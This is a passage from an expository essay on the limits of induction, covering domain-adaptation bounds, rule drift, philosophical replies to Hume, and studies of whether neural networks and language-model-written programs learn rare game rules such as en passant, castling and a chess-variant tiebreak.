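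A change in a feature's distribution can make a learned rule fail even if the target rule ignores that feature. Suppose that the right answer is x₁, and that another feature, x₂, is 0 throughout training. A learner that adopts the rule "x₁ if x₂ is 0, otherwise the opposite of x₁" fits the whole sample, but gets every case wrong if x₂ is 1 throughout deployment. A preference for rules that use few features reduces this risk, because fewer features then have to stay the same. If the target rule and the learned rule each use at most k features, at most 2k features have to keep their distribution. Searching for the right k among many features takes a larger sample, but the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

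Aaronson and colleagues also offer this as a reply to Goodman, because "green" depends only on the object, while "grue" also depends on the date. The reply assumes that the world is already divided into features, and that colour is one of them but grue-colour is not. The choice of features matters in chess too. En passant depends on the previous move, and castling depends on whether the king has moved before, so a watcher who records only where the pieces stand misses both facts. No rule about board positions is then correct, so learnable regularity fails even though the world hasn't changed.

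### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, approach the problem from the side of the learner, who often has plenty of cases from the new setting but doesn't know the right answers to them. A new email user, for example, has an inbox full of messages that nobody has marked as spam or not. Their bound for any candidate rule h is

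deployment error(h) ≤ training error(h) + ½d + λ.

The training error is the familiar term. The second term measures how much the training and deployment distributions differ with respect to this learner's candidate rules. Any two candidates h and h′ disagree on some share of cases in training and some share in deployment. The largest difference between these two shares, over all pairs of candidates, is ½d. A change in the cases that never affects how often any two candidates disagree adds nothing to this term.

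The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error in training and error in deployment that any single candidate rule achieves. It is large when the same input has different right answers in the two settings, or when the candidate rules are too simple to fit both.

The proof compares h with h*, the candidate that achieves λ. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement can exceed the training rate by at most ½d, and in training they could disagree only where at least one of them was wrong. Adding these bounds gives the three terms.

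The two distributions differ only in the share of stalemates, which rises from 0.1% to 5% of cases at the children's tournament, so ½d is at most 4.9 percentage points. λ is zero if the candidates include the Laws of Chess, which are right in both settings. For the watcher with an error of 1%, the bound is then 5.9%, almost exactly the true figure and far below the 50% given by the multiplying bound.

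For London and Naples, the important quantity is λ. Suppose the same positions come up equally often in both cities, and the chance to capture en passant arises in 2% of cases. Then d is zero. But the right answer in each of those cases is reversed between the two cities, so every candidate gets it wrong in one of them, and λ is at least 2%. A visitor who knows the London rules perfectly is wrong in exactly 2% of cases in Naples.

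The learner can estimate d without knowing any right answers, roughly by training a program to tell which source a case came from and seeing how well it does. The theorem adds a large allowance for sampling error to this estimate. With 10,000 cases from each source and candidates of VC dimension 10, the allowance is about 57 percentage points at 99% confidence. With a million cases from each, it is still about 7. To estimate λ, the learner needs some right answers from the new setting.

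Aaronson and colleagues say that requiring d to be small is far too strict, and that real problems almost never meet this condition. For example, if some candidate rules depend on the red pixel, two of them can agree on every training photograph and disagree on every new one. The bound then exceeds 100%, even though an ordinary program would do perfectly well. Their own condition avoids this problem, but the learner can check only half of it, because it can check which features its own rule uses but not which ones the target rule uses.

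### Why neither condition can go

Researchers call it covariate shift when every case keeps its right answer from one setting to the next. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that, even under this assumption, neither a small distance between the distributions nor a candidate that is good in both settings is enough alone to guarantee success. This holds for every method that sees no right answers from the deployment setting.

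One of their examples resembles a very long row of chessboard squares. The learner considers only rules that label squares "yes" up to some point in the row and "no" after it. The training cases are all dark squares, whose correct answer is "no", and the deployment cases are all light squares, whose correct answer is "yes". Covariate shift holds because no square has different answers in the two settings. Every stretch of the row contains nearly the same fraction of the dark squares as of the light ones, so the distance between the distributions is tiny. The learner finds a rule that is perfect in training but gets nearly every light square wrong. No other method could reliably do better, because the data would be exactly the same if the correct answer for the light squares were also "no".

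The opposite failure occurs after the endgame lessons described earlier, where a visitor never sees castling. The Laws of chess are correct in both the lessons and full games, so a good candidate rule exists and every case keeps its answer. But the two distributions of cases are far apart, and the visitor can't tell from the lessons whether castling is allowed.

A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that look most like the new cases. According to the same paper, this can greatly reduce the error on one task and greatly increase it on another with the same training data. More data from the new setting can help, but Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible cases grows. In some of the settings they studied, most of these examples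 could be ones without answers, which are usually much cheaper to collect.

### When the rule itself drifts

The target rule may also change gradually while the learner is still learning it. Suppose that from one game to the next, the right answer changes for at most a share Δ of cases. A learner that relies on the last n games then has two sources of error. If n is small, many wrong candidates still fit, which adds roughly K/n, where K = ln|H| + ln(1/δ) is the bracket from the finite-class theorem. If n is large, the oldest games follow a rule that may since have changed on a share nΔ of cases. Leaving out constant factors,

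error ≈ K/n + nΔ.

The error is smallest when n = √(K/Δ), where it equals 2√(KΔ). To halve this minimum, the drift would have to be four times slower.

If K is 37.6, as in the castling example, and the rule changes on one case in a million per game, the learner should use about the last 6,100 games and can expect an error of about 1.2%. If the rule changes a hundred times as fast, the learner should use about the last 610 games and can expect an error of about 12%. These are rough figures for the worst case, in which the changes add up instead of cancelling out.

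Drift is especially bad for rare rules because it forces the learner to discard old games. At the Lichess rate, 6,100 games have a 94% chance of containing a promotion to a bishop, but 610 games have only a 25% chance. The old games are still a good guide to unchanged rules, but the learner doesn't know which rules those are. After a sudden change, the learner may be wrong about every affected case until some new ones show the change, which can take a long time if such cases are rare.

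### Does this answer Hume?

Hume argued that nobody can establish that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, because every argument from experience already assumes it. The finite-class theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it starts by assuming that the next case comes from the same distribution as the sample, which is a version of the same assumption. If the watcher defends it by pointing out that the club's games have always followed the same rules, Hume's objection applies to that argument too.

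Aaronson claims only that the theorem describes a nontrivial class of situations in which induction works with high probability. In his example, someone has seen 500 ravens, all of them black. If these ravens were drawn independently from the same source as the next one, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of ravens from that source are any other colour. Hume could accept this calculation and still ask what justifies assuming that the ravens were drawn this way.

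Aaronson also sees the theorem as a partial justification for preferring simple rules. There are at most 2^b rules that each take b bits to write down, and the sample that the theorem requires grows only in proportion to b. The learner only has to decide which rules to consider, whereas a Bayesian has to give each one an initial probability. But the learner has to make an assumption about how the cases arise, which a Bayesian doesn't.

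He regards the assumption of an unchanged distribution as the theory's most serious drawback. It suits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not a scientist like Einstein, who predicts phenomena unlike any seen before. In 2011 he called finding a mathematical model of that kind of learning an outstanding open problem. His later work with Lee and Li partly addresses the problem by allowing for new cases, but only if they are new in features that don't matter.

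The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni introduced philosophers to a related theory in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007). They consider a learner that picks, from a limited set, the rule that best fits the data so far. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had shown that this learner will get ever closer to the best rule in the set, whatever the probabilities in the world, if and only if the set has a finite VC dimension. The world must still contain a stable regularity. Strevens (2009) notes in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* that, by Harman and Kulkarni's own account, a version of Hume's problem remains even then.

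Strevens's main criticism is that such guarantees justify methods, not the beliefs that the methods produce. He imagines a traveller about to board an aircraft. A traditional philosopher of science can tell her that there is good reason to believe the theory of aerodynamics behind its design. Someone who relies only on long-run guarantees can tell her only that scientists arrived at the theory by a method that will eventually lead to the truth.

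The criticism is strongest against guarantees with no time limit. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) gives an exact condition for one such guarantee, that a learner predicting one case after another will eventually stop making mistakes. The candidate rules must form a countable series of sets, each of which a learner could master within some fixed number of mistakes. But even when this condition holds, the learner cannot tell whether it has made its last mistake.

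The finite-class theorem gives a number of cases after which the error is probably small. This makes it more useful to the traveller, but it doesn't fully answer Strevens. The probability 1 − δ is how often the method succeeds over many samples, not the probability that this particular theory is nearly right. The guarantee also applies to the flight only if the flight comes from the same distribution as the tests.

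Strevens also has two objections to what the learner ends up with. First, Harman and Kulkarni's learner looks for the best yes-or-no prediction, which needn't be true. If White wins 55% of the games from some chess opening and Black wins the rest, the best prediction is that White always wins, which everyone knows is false. Second, one of the methods they discuss simply predicts that a new case will turn out like the most similar old ones. Strevens doubts that anyone would want a science that consisted of an enormous data bank and this rule, however good its guarantee.

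The other objection is to the proposal that VC dimension is what scientists mean by simplicity. The proposal works well for the curves y = a sin bx, which have only two adjustable numbers but can pass close to almost any set of points, and so have infinite VC dimension. It works less well for Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that there was another planet, and found Neptune. They tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Newton's theory can be made to fit many different observations in this way, yet it is a standard example of a simple explanation.

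Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, rejects the search for a general justification of induction. He holds that inductive inferences are licensed by facts about their particular subject, not by a universal rule. Someone watching a single game of chess may infer that all bishops move diagonally, because in chess all pieces of a kind move alike. The watcher may not infer that all chess players wear glasses, even if both players do. The two inferences have the same form, and we can tell which is justified only from what we know about chess and about people.

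On Norton's view, Valiant's conditions are facts about a particular domain rather than principles of reasoning. New chess games follow the same rules as old ones because FIDE publishes the Laws and organisers enforce them; in 1808 the rules were less consistent from game to game. People can check such facts and may find them false. The weakness of Norton's view as an answer to Hume is that these facts themselves rest on earlier inductions, including the belief that organisers will keep enforcing the Laws. His view breaks one large question into many smaller ones. People can settle some of these in practice, but the general sceptic can raise the same doubt about each.

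In his review for SIAM News, Davis also objects that PAC learning covers only some of what people call learning. It suits a learner who receives labelled examples of a category that has an exact definition. But people also know that each animal belongs to one species, and they presumably learned this without labelled examples, by noticing that animals fall into groups whose members look alike, behave alike and breed only with each other. Valiant denies that learning from unlabelled examples is a useful concept for studying natural learning, a view Davis finds too narrow.

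Feynman's watcher has to do some of this kind of learning before the theorem can apply. The calculation for castling started from 30 features and a list of possible rules, and no theorem about choosing from a list explains how the watcher got that list. Someone who has never heard of chess first has to notice that the pieces come in six kinds, that the players take turns, and that a king and a rook moving together count as one move.

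## Do models trained on game records learn the rare rules?

A neural network trained on chess records has even less information than Feynman's watcher, because the records don't show the board. They list moves such as "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3", where each move names the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Castling appears only as a king moving two squares, so the network must infer from later moves that a rook moved too. An en passant capture is written like any other pawn move, and the notation doesn't show which pawn was removed.

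Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence and gives a probability for each item that could come next. Researchers start with random settings, run millions of games through the network, and keep adjusting the settings so that the items that really came next become more probable. In symbols, training reduces

−Σ log p(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁),

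where aₜ is the t-th item in a game. Nobody tells the network any rules. An illegal move gets a low probability only because it never comes next, and a legal blunder gets one because it rarely does.

The largest samples contain many examples of some rare rules. Several of the networks below learned from 16 million Lichess games, which at the rates given earlier should contain about 240,000 en passant captures and 7,600 promotions to a bishop. Lu and Zhang's small language models needed only 10 to 100 appearances to learn most of their invented facts. So for these two rules, the question is whether the network learns the general rule from the many examples it sees. The ban on castling through check is a harder case, because no record contains an example of it.

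### How a high share of legal moves can mislead

The usual test feeds the network the start of an unseen game, takes the move it rates most probable, and checks whether that move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can score well on this test without having learned the game. In the paper's version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes an illegal move only if that column is already full. On a board with 1,000 rows, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

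The test also can't detect that a network has failed to learn a rule such as en passant. Like the chess player who has never heard of the rule, the network could still make only legal moves. Its score would fall only if an opponent's en passant capture caused errors in its later predictions.

Finally, the test measures the rate of legal predictions per move. In games of 70 moves, a network whose predictions are legal 99.85% of the time still makes about one illegal prediction every ten games.

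Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests. A model should allow exactly the same continuations after two records that lead to the same position, and different continuations after two that lead to different positions, though the difference may not appear at the next move. For example, if a chess king moves forward and later moves back, the board may look as it did before, but castling is no longer legal. As long as a bishop stands between the king and the rook, the legal next moves are the same whether or not the king has moved, so a test of single moves can't show whether the network has kept track of the lost right to castle.

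### Early chess models

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a transformer on 200,000 games. They gave it the first 51 to 100 moves of an unseen game and the square of the piece that moved next, and asked where that piece moved. Its first choice was legal in 97.7% of 1,000 cases, compared with 74.0% for a network trained on 15,000 games. When they named a different piece that could also have moved, the first network's figure fell to 91.9%. Players often had no reason to move the other piece, so the training games contained fewer such moves.

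They also checked how many of the legal squares the network could find. If a piece had five legal destinations, they counted how many of the network's top five guesses were legal. On average, 85.6% were. They left pawns out of the test because pawns have few moves to choose from, so it covered neither en passant nor promotion. It probably included little castling either, because players have usually castled well before the 51st move.

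Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million Lichess games, and 99.8% of the larger network's moves were legal. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so it wasn't repeating memorized games. It won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves.

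Part of the network's drop in win rate after random openings probably came from predicting weak play, because a random opening looks like the work of weak players, rather than from failing in unfamiliar positions. Karvonen found a pattern in the network's activations (its internal numbers) that tracked the players' skill, and strengthening that pattern raised the win rate after random openings to 43.2%. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't know the rules.

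*Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (Fauber, 2024) reports that small language models already trained on ordinary text learned to propose legal chess moves from up to a million examples. The data were repetitive, with only about 80,000 different pairs of position and move among 10 million, and Fauber kept common early positions in both the training set and the test set. The examples also list only where the pieces stand. En passant and castling depend on earlier moves as well, so no amount of such data could teach either rule completely.

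### An opening withheld from training

The strongest evidence that a network can handle unseen cases comes from Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. In unseen games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

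Othello has four possible first moves. Li and colleagues built another set of 20 million games that excluded every game beginning with one of them, C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The network trained on this set still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. Even if that figure is an average over test games with all four openings, the error rate after C5 can't be much above 0.08%. No training game began with C5, so the network can't have relied on memorised sequences in those games.

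Li and colleagues point out that some of the boards in the withheld games can also arise through other move orders. More importantly, they withheld cases, not a rule. Discs change colour in the same way after C5 as after any other opening, so the network still saw every rule of Othello applied in the remaining games. Björnsson's program was in a similar position when it accepted a long bishop capture that it could build from shorter moves. An experimenter could withhold a rule from a chess network by removing every game with an en passant capture. Nothing in the remaining games would then show that such a capture is legal, however well the network had learned everything else.

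### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, ask whether chess networks are *sound*. A network is sound if it picks a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished. A single illegal move makes a network unsound, even in a game that nobody would ever play, so it is unsurprising that a network fails, and how easily it fails is more informative than whether it does.

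They trained 24 networks, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained random games, and three contained games played by people or chess programs. The first objective was the usual one, predicting the next item. The second gave the network all the legal options at each step, with equal probabilities, which is closer to the labelled examples of Gold's informant. The other two combined each of these with the task of reporting where the pieces stood.

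The attacker plays White. At each turn, it picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Balogh and Jelasity played 1,000 games against each network, all starting with ten moves from that network's training data. They counted the attack as successful if the network played an illegal move or ended the game before it was over.

The table gives results for the six networks with the usual objective. The last column gives results for a variant of the attack that sums the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the most probable one.

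| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary tests | Games failed against a random opponent | Games failed against the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67% | 99% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 82% | 100% |
| 8 million by chess programs | 99.8% | 15% | 64% |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 99.9% | 11% | 48% |

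Across all four objectives, 99.75% to 99.98% of the moves made by networks trained on the three largest datasets were legal in ordinary tests. But none of the 24 networks was sound, and neither were another 24 that used a different design called Llama.

The Lichess network seems the most reliable in the table, but Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its own good moves were leading it back to familiar positions. They replaced the ten familiar opening moves with random legal ones. The original attack had succeeded in just over 38% of games, and its success rate rose to 66.7% after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. An opponent that played at random succeeded in 24%, 36% and 50% of games in the same three conditions, so the failures don't depend entirely on a clever attacker.

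Some of the failures are related to game length. Balogh and Jelasity had removed every game of more than 150 moves from the training data, and many networks became extremely unreliable as soon as a game passed that point. The rules of chess are the same after move 150, but the networks had no examples from there on. A routine step in preparing the data had biased the sample. The cutoff may also account for part of the rise after random openings, because a game that starts with 60 random moves is already closer to the limit.

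### Random games or expert games?

Random play has an advantage as a source of rules, because random players don't avoid bad legal moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) notes that the moves in the random Othello games were chosen uniformly from the legal ones. In chess, a player who chose this way would promote to a bishop as often as to a queen. But random play also makes some rules rarer than they are in human games. The same player would probably castle much less often than people do, because castling would be only one of about 30 options and the king would often have moved already.

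In Othello, the network trained on random games learned the rules much better than the one trained on championship games. When Li and colleagues trained their network on championship games, 5.17% of its first choices were illegal, about 500 times the rate for random games. Vafa and colleagues applied stricter tests to the same two networks. In one, they compared the continuations each network allowed after two different game records that led to the same board. The random-game network allowed the same continuations 98% of the time, and the championship network almost never did. They then replaced 10% of each network's moves with other legal moves. The random-game network still completed 97% of its games legally, but the championship network completed only 5%.

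The comparison isn't fair, though, because the random set had 20 million games and the championship set about 112,000. Karvonen suspected that the human set was too small, so he used 120 times as many human games for chess. The first test also has a problem, because Vafa and colleagues counted a move as allowed only if the network gave it a probability above 1%, and a network that imitates experts may give a legal but terrible move less than that. The test with replaced moves avoids this problem because it counts only illegal moves.

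An experiment with taxi routes in Manhattan suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for three kinds of routes: shortest routes, near-shortest routes that allowed for traffic, and random walks. They then forced detours by replacing 10% of the turns with other valid ones.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
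|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 99% | 8% |
| Near-shortest | 31 million | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 100% |

Training on ten times as many routes of much the same kind did not help, but tripling the number again with more varied routes nearly removed the problem. The networks also differed in size, but the near-shortest and random-walk networks were equally large.

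In chess, the evidence is mixed. Balogh and Jelasity trained one network on 500,000 human games and another on 500,000 random games. When each was tested on games of its own kind, the two had almost the same share of legal moves. Against a random opponent, the network trained on random games failed more often. With the largest sets, human games seem far better. The Lichess network failed in 11% of games against a random opponent, while the network trained on 10 million random games failed in 67%.

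But the Lichess network's games were also much shorter, averaging about 50 moves after the opening, compared with about 107 for the other network. This is probably because a network that imitates competent players soon checkmates an opponent who moves at random. The Lichess network therefore had fewer chances to make an error, and its games seldom came near the 150-move limit. If we count only illegal moves, not wrongly declared endings, the reported rates are much closer, at 4.9% and 9.3% of games.

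Training on random games worked better for learning when a game ends. Balogh and Jelasity gave the networks 11,000 complete games that finished in checkmate or stalemate, and counted a success if the network predicted the end after the last move and nowhere earlier. The network trained on 10 million random games succeeded in 68% of cases, the Lichess network in 31%, and the network trained on high-quality games in 4%. People often resign or agree to a draw, and only about 6% of the high-quality games and 30% of the Lichess games had reached an ending required by the rules. Resignations and agreed draws can't fully explain the lower success rates, because the games by chess programs were all played to the end and the network trained on them still succeeded in only 25% of cases.

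Giving the Lichess network all the legal options at each step doubled its success at recognising the end of a game, to 61%, and raised its share of legal moves from 99.85% to 99.98%. The games were the same, so the improvement came from better information about each position. Listing the legal options requires a program with the rules built in, which someone learning from records alone doesn't have.

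### Chess positions unlike any in training

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They trained a larger transformer on about 525 million positions, each labelled with Stockfish's top move. They excluded every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The promotion moves that lead to such positions could still appear as labels.

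In ordinary positions, all of the network's moves were legal. In the unfamiliar ones, the share depended on how far they were from the training data:

| Positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles and test positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% |
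| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% |

Mészáros and colleagues call this compositional generalisation, because the network applies what it has learned about single pieces to new arrangements of them, such as a board with a third queen, which moves like the first two. On the boards full of knights and rooks, however, almost one move in ten was illegal. Move quality also fell, with only 2% of moves matching Stockfish's first choice, compared with 56% in ordinary test positions.

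These results conflict less with Balogh and Jelasity's than they seem to. Mészáros and colleagues report legality per move in sampled positions, while Balogh and Jelasity measure failures per game against an opponent that searches for them. A player whose moves are legal 97% of the time would finish a 40-move game without an illegal move only about three times in ten. Mészáros and colleagues' network also had an easier task, because its input included the position of every piece, the remaining castling rights and whether an en passant capture was possible. It didn't have to work these out from a list of moves.

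### Does the network keep track of the board?

Li and colleagues tested whether their Othello network represented the board by training a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's activations. The probe's error was 1.7% at best, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. They then altered the activations so that the probe's output showed a disc of a different colour, and the Othello network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Karvonen erased a piece from a chess network's activations, which raised the share of its moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 41% to 92%.

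Balogh and Jelasity found a much weaker connection. One of their attacks chose moves to make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible, and it was often less effective than random play. This attack also provoked illegal moves from the Lichess network that had been trained to report the board. About 98% of those moves were illegal on the board that the probe read from the same network. The correct information was in the network's activations, but the network didn't fully use it when choosing moves.

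Both findings could be right, because a network might use the board in its middle layers and only carry a copy of it to the last layer. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, while in Karvonen's larger network the board was clearest at the twelfth of 16 layers. Either way, a probe that reads the board accurately doesn't show that the network applies every rule to it.

### Errors by rule

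None of these studies reports separate error rates for castling, en passant and promotion. Balogh and Jelasity sort illegal moves into categories, but one category combines illegal castling and incorrect promotion with jumping over pieces and capturing the enemy king. They also count illegal moves by piece. These were mostly king moves for networks trained on random games, and mostly pawn moves for networks trained on large sets of human or computer games with the usual objective. Pawns have more special rules than any other piece, but the counts don't show which of those rules the networks broke.

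The closest thing to a breakdown by rule concerns check. A player in check must deal with it at once, and no player may make a move that leaves their own king in check. Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the moves their best-trained ordinary network got wrong for this reason, when they had named the piece that really moved next:

| Situation | Illegal moves | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| King in check, another piece moves | 7 | 26 |
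| King in check, king moves | 1 | 27 |
| King not in check, king moves | 4 | 101 |
| King not in check, another piece moves | 0 | 835 |

When the king was in check and another piece had to block the attack or capture the attacker, the network's move was illegal 27% of the time. These situations made up less than 3% of the cases, so they added only 0.7 percentage points to the overall error rate. The 27% is a rough figure because it comes from only 26 cases. But the error rate in the same situation was higher, at 16 out of 33, when the researchers named a piece that hadn't moved in the real game.

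Rarity may not be the only cause. As the training set grew from 15,000 to 200,000 games, the number of moves that broke a piece's own movement rules fell from 168 to 1, while the number that left the king in check fell only from 40 to 12. Avoiding the second kind of error requires combining the positions of several pieces, which may be harder to learn than how one piece moves. Mészáros and colleagues found the same weakness in a network that was given the board position. In their 1,000 puzzles with unfamiliar material, it made only four illegal moves, all with a piece that was shielding its own king.

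## What happens when a language model writes a game's rules from sample games?

A language model can write a game's rules as a program that people can read and a computer can run, whereas a network trained on game records has no written rules to inspect. Researchers call this kind of program a code world model. A world model is any representation of what a game allows and what follows from each move.

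In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a Python program for each of ten games. The model received the game's rules in ordinary English and the records of five matches between players who moved at random. The program had to list the legal moves in a position, work out the position after each move, and determine when the game was over and who had won. The researchers turned every recorded move into a test. When the program's result differed from the record, the model received the error message and revised the program. This continued until the program passed every test or the model had used up 500 attempts.

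A search algorithm then played the game. Before each move, it used the finished program to try out many continuations and chose the move that did best.

In nine of the ten games, this method beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. Many of the wins were forfeits, mostly because Gemini wasn't told which moves were legal and tried illegal ones. It forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 of 200 in a chess-like game that the researchers had invented. If illegal moves are the main problem, a program that only checks legality may be enough. *AutoHarness* (2026) uses such a program and lets the language model choose among the legal moves.

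Lehrach and colleagues also tested the programs on 10,000 new moves from games that mixed random and skilled players. The programs for four of the five games without hidden information made no errors. In three games with hidden information, the programs had reproduced every recorded move but got between 0.2% and 1.9% of the new moves wrong. The model never produced a program that passed all the tests for gin rummy, which has complicated scoring.

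The backgammon programs were right about 99.93% of the new moves, but they won only 7–8% of games against the same search algorithm using the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two players as similarly good and don't discuss this result, so it isn't clear that errors on the remaining 0.07% caused the losses.

### A tiebreak left out of the description

Lehrach and colleagues gave their model a full description of each game, so the program it wrote could include a rule that was missing from the five sample games. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) left one rule out of the description. The rule was a tiebreak he added to the chess-like game, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general on a five-by-five board. If both generals are still alive after 100 moves, counting both players' moves, the player with more pieces wins. Without the tiebreak,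 the game would be a draw.

Aguilar Martín tried six other rules, five of them in Connect Four, before finding a suitable one. The rules that mattered a lot to a good player also decided between 12% and 75% of random games, so a sample of 40 games would almost never miss them. The rarer ones hardly mattered. The tiebreak is rare in random games but important to skilled players, because random players tend to lose their generals early, while skilled players often survive to move 100.

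He found that the tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. He says it decides about half of skilled games, which are games between search algorithms that use the true rules. That looks too high, because only 43% or 27.5% of skilled games reached the move limit in his other measurements. Either way, the tiebreak decides a far larger share of skilled games than of random ones.

By the formula derived earlier, 40 random games all miss the tiebreak with probability

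(1 − 0.0253)^40 ≈ 0.36.

With only five games, as in the original method, the figure would be 88%.

Aguilar Martín had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini write the program 20 times. Each time, the model received the description without the tiebreak and a new sample of 40 random games, which also served as the test. Nine programs passed with a perfect score, but all nine lacked the tiebreak rule because it never decided a game in their samples. In ten other samples, the tiebreak did decide at least one game, and all ten programs written from them failed. The remaining program failed for unrelated reasons, although its sample didn't contain the tiebreak.

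A search algorithm using each of the nine programs then played 120 games against the same algorithm using the true rules. Counting a draw as half a win, the programs scored 34.5% on average, while the true rules scored 49.9% against themselves. All nine scored below that, by 11 to 19 percentage points. When the description included the tiebreak, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%.

A program that a language model writes may have other faults, so Aguilar Martín also measured the effect of the omission alone. He compared two hand-written programs, in 2,400 games each, that differed only in the tiebreak. The complete program scored 49.5% against the true rules and the other scored 40.4%, so the omission lowered the score by 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 11.7).

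Measuring accuracy position by position would hardly have shown the problem, because the programs that passed matched the true rules in at least 98% of the positions their own search visited. Positions at the move limit with unequal numbers of pieces made up less than 1% of the total, but they decided the outcome of games.

### Expected harm

Aguilar Martín combines the chance of missing a rule with the cost of leaving it out. Write κ for the average loss per game when a program without the rule gets through the test. There are two possibilities:

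- With probability (1 − r)^n, the sample doesn't contain the rule. The program passes without it, at a cost of κ.
- Otherwise, the sample contains the rule. The program either includes it or fails the test, so nobody uses a program without it and the omission costs nothing.

The average over both is

expected harm = κ(1 − r)^n.

For the tiebreak and 40 games, the average loss over many possible samples is 0.091 × 0.358, or about 3.3 percentage points of win rate. In any one case, the user of an accepted program loses either nothing or about nine points, and can't tell which from the test result.

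Aguilar Martín made the rule more or less rare by changing the move limit, since fewer random games last until a later limit. The table applies the 9.1-point cost to his measured frequencies. (His own table uses a rounder cost of 12 points, which makes every loss about a third larger.)

| Move limit | Random games decided by the tiebreak | Chance that 40 games miss it | Expected loss, 20 test games | 40 test games | 80 test games |
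|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20.8% | 0.01% | 0.1 points | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 60 | 10.7% | 1.1% | 0.9 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63% | 7.2 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 8.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

The loss is negligible while the rule is common enough for the test to catch, then climbs towards the full 9.1 points as the rule becomes rarer. When new cases come from the same source as the sample, the corresponding formula is r(1 − r)^n, so very rare rules do little harm. Here κ replaces the first r. If skilled players keep reaching the rule however rare it is in random play, making it rarer there makes it harder to catch without reducing the harm from missing it.

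Aguilar Martín proved that the factor (1 − r)^n is exact when the sample games are independent, but he measured κ in experiments with one game and one search algorithm. The assumption that κ stays the same when the move limit changes rests on the same experiments. He checked it by counting how many games reached the limit. As the limit rose from 30 to 60 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 13% to 7%, while the share of skilled games rose from 18% to 24% to 27.5%. With 120 games at each setting, the rise for skilled games could be chance. The check stopped at 100, so the last two rows of the table rely on the pattern continuing. With a high enough limit, skilled games would also end before reaching it, and κ would fall.

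He also proved that κ can't exceed the probability that, during a game, the search runs the program on a position where the missing rule matters. Two games played with the same random choices, one with the complete program and one with the incomplete one, are identical until the search first runs the program on such a position. Their results can differ only if that happens, and then by at most one win. This probability can be higher than the share of games that actually reach such a position, because the search also examines positions that never come up in play.

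### Why the sample can't supply the missing rule

If none of the 40 games used the tiebreak, a program that includes it and an otherwise identical program that calls every tied game a draw will give the same answer for every move in the sample. Any score that depends only on those answers, such as the share of moves reproduced or the probability of the data, will therefore be the same for both programs.

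The four oatmeal rules had the same problem. A larger model or more rounds of revision can't help, because nothing in the sample favours one program over the other. A learner might still include the tiebreak if it had seen a similar rule in another game, or if the description mentioned one. But then the rule would have come from prior knowledge or the text, and the sample would have fitted a wrong guess equally well.

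This argument covers only samples that don't contain the rule. Aguilar Martín found that his models also failed when it was there.

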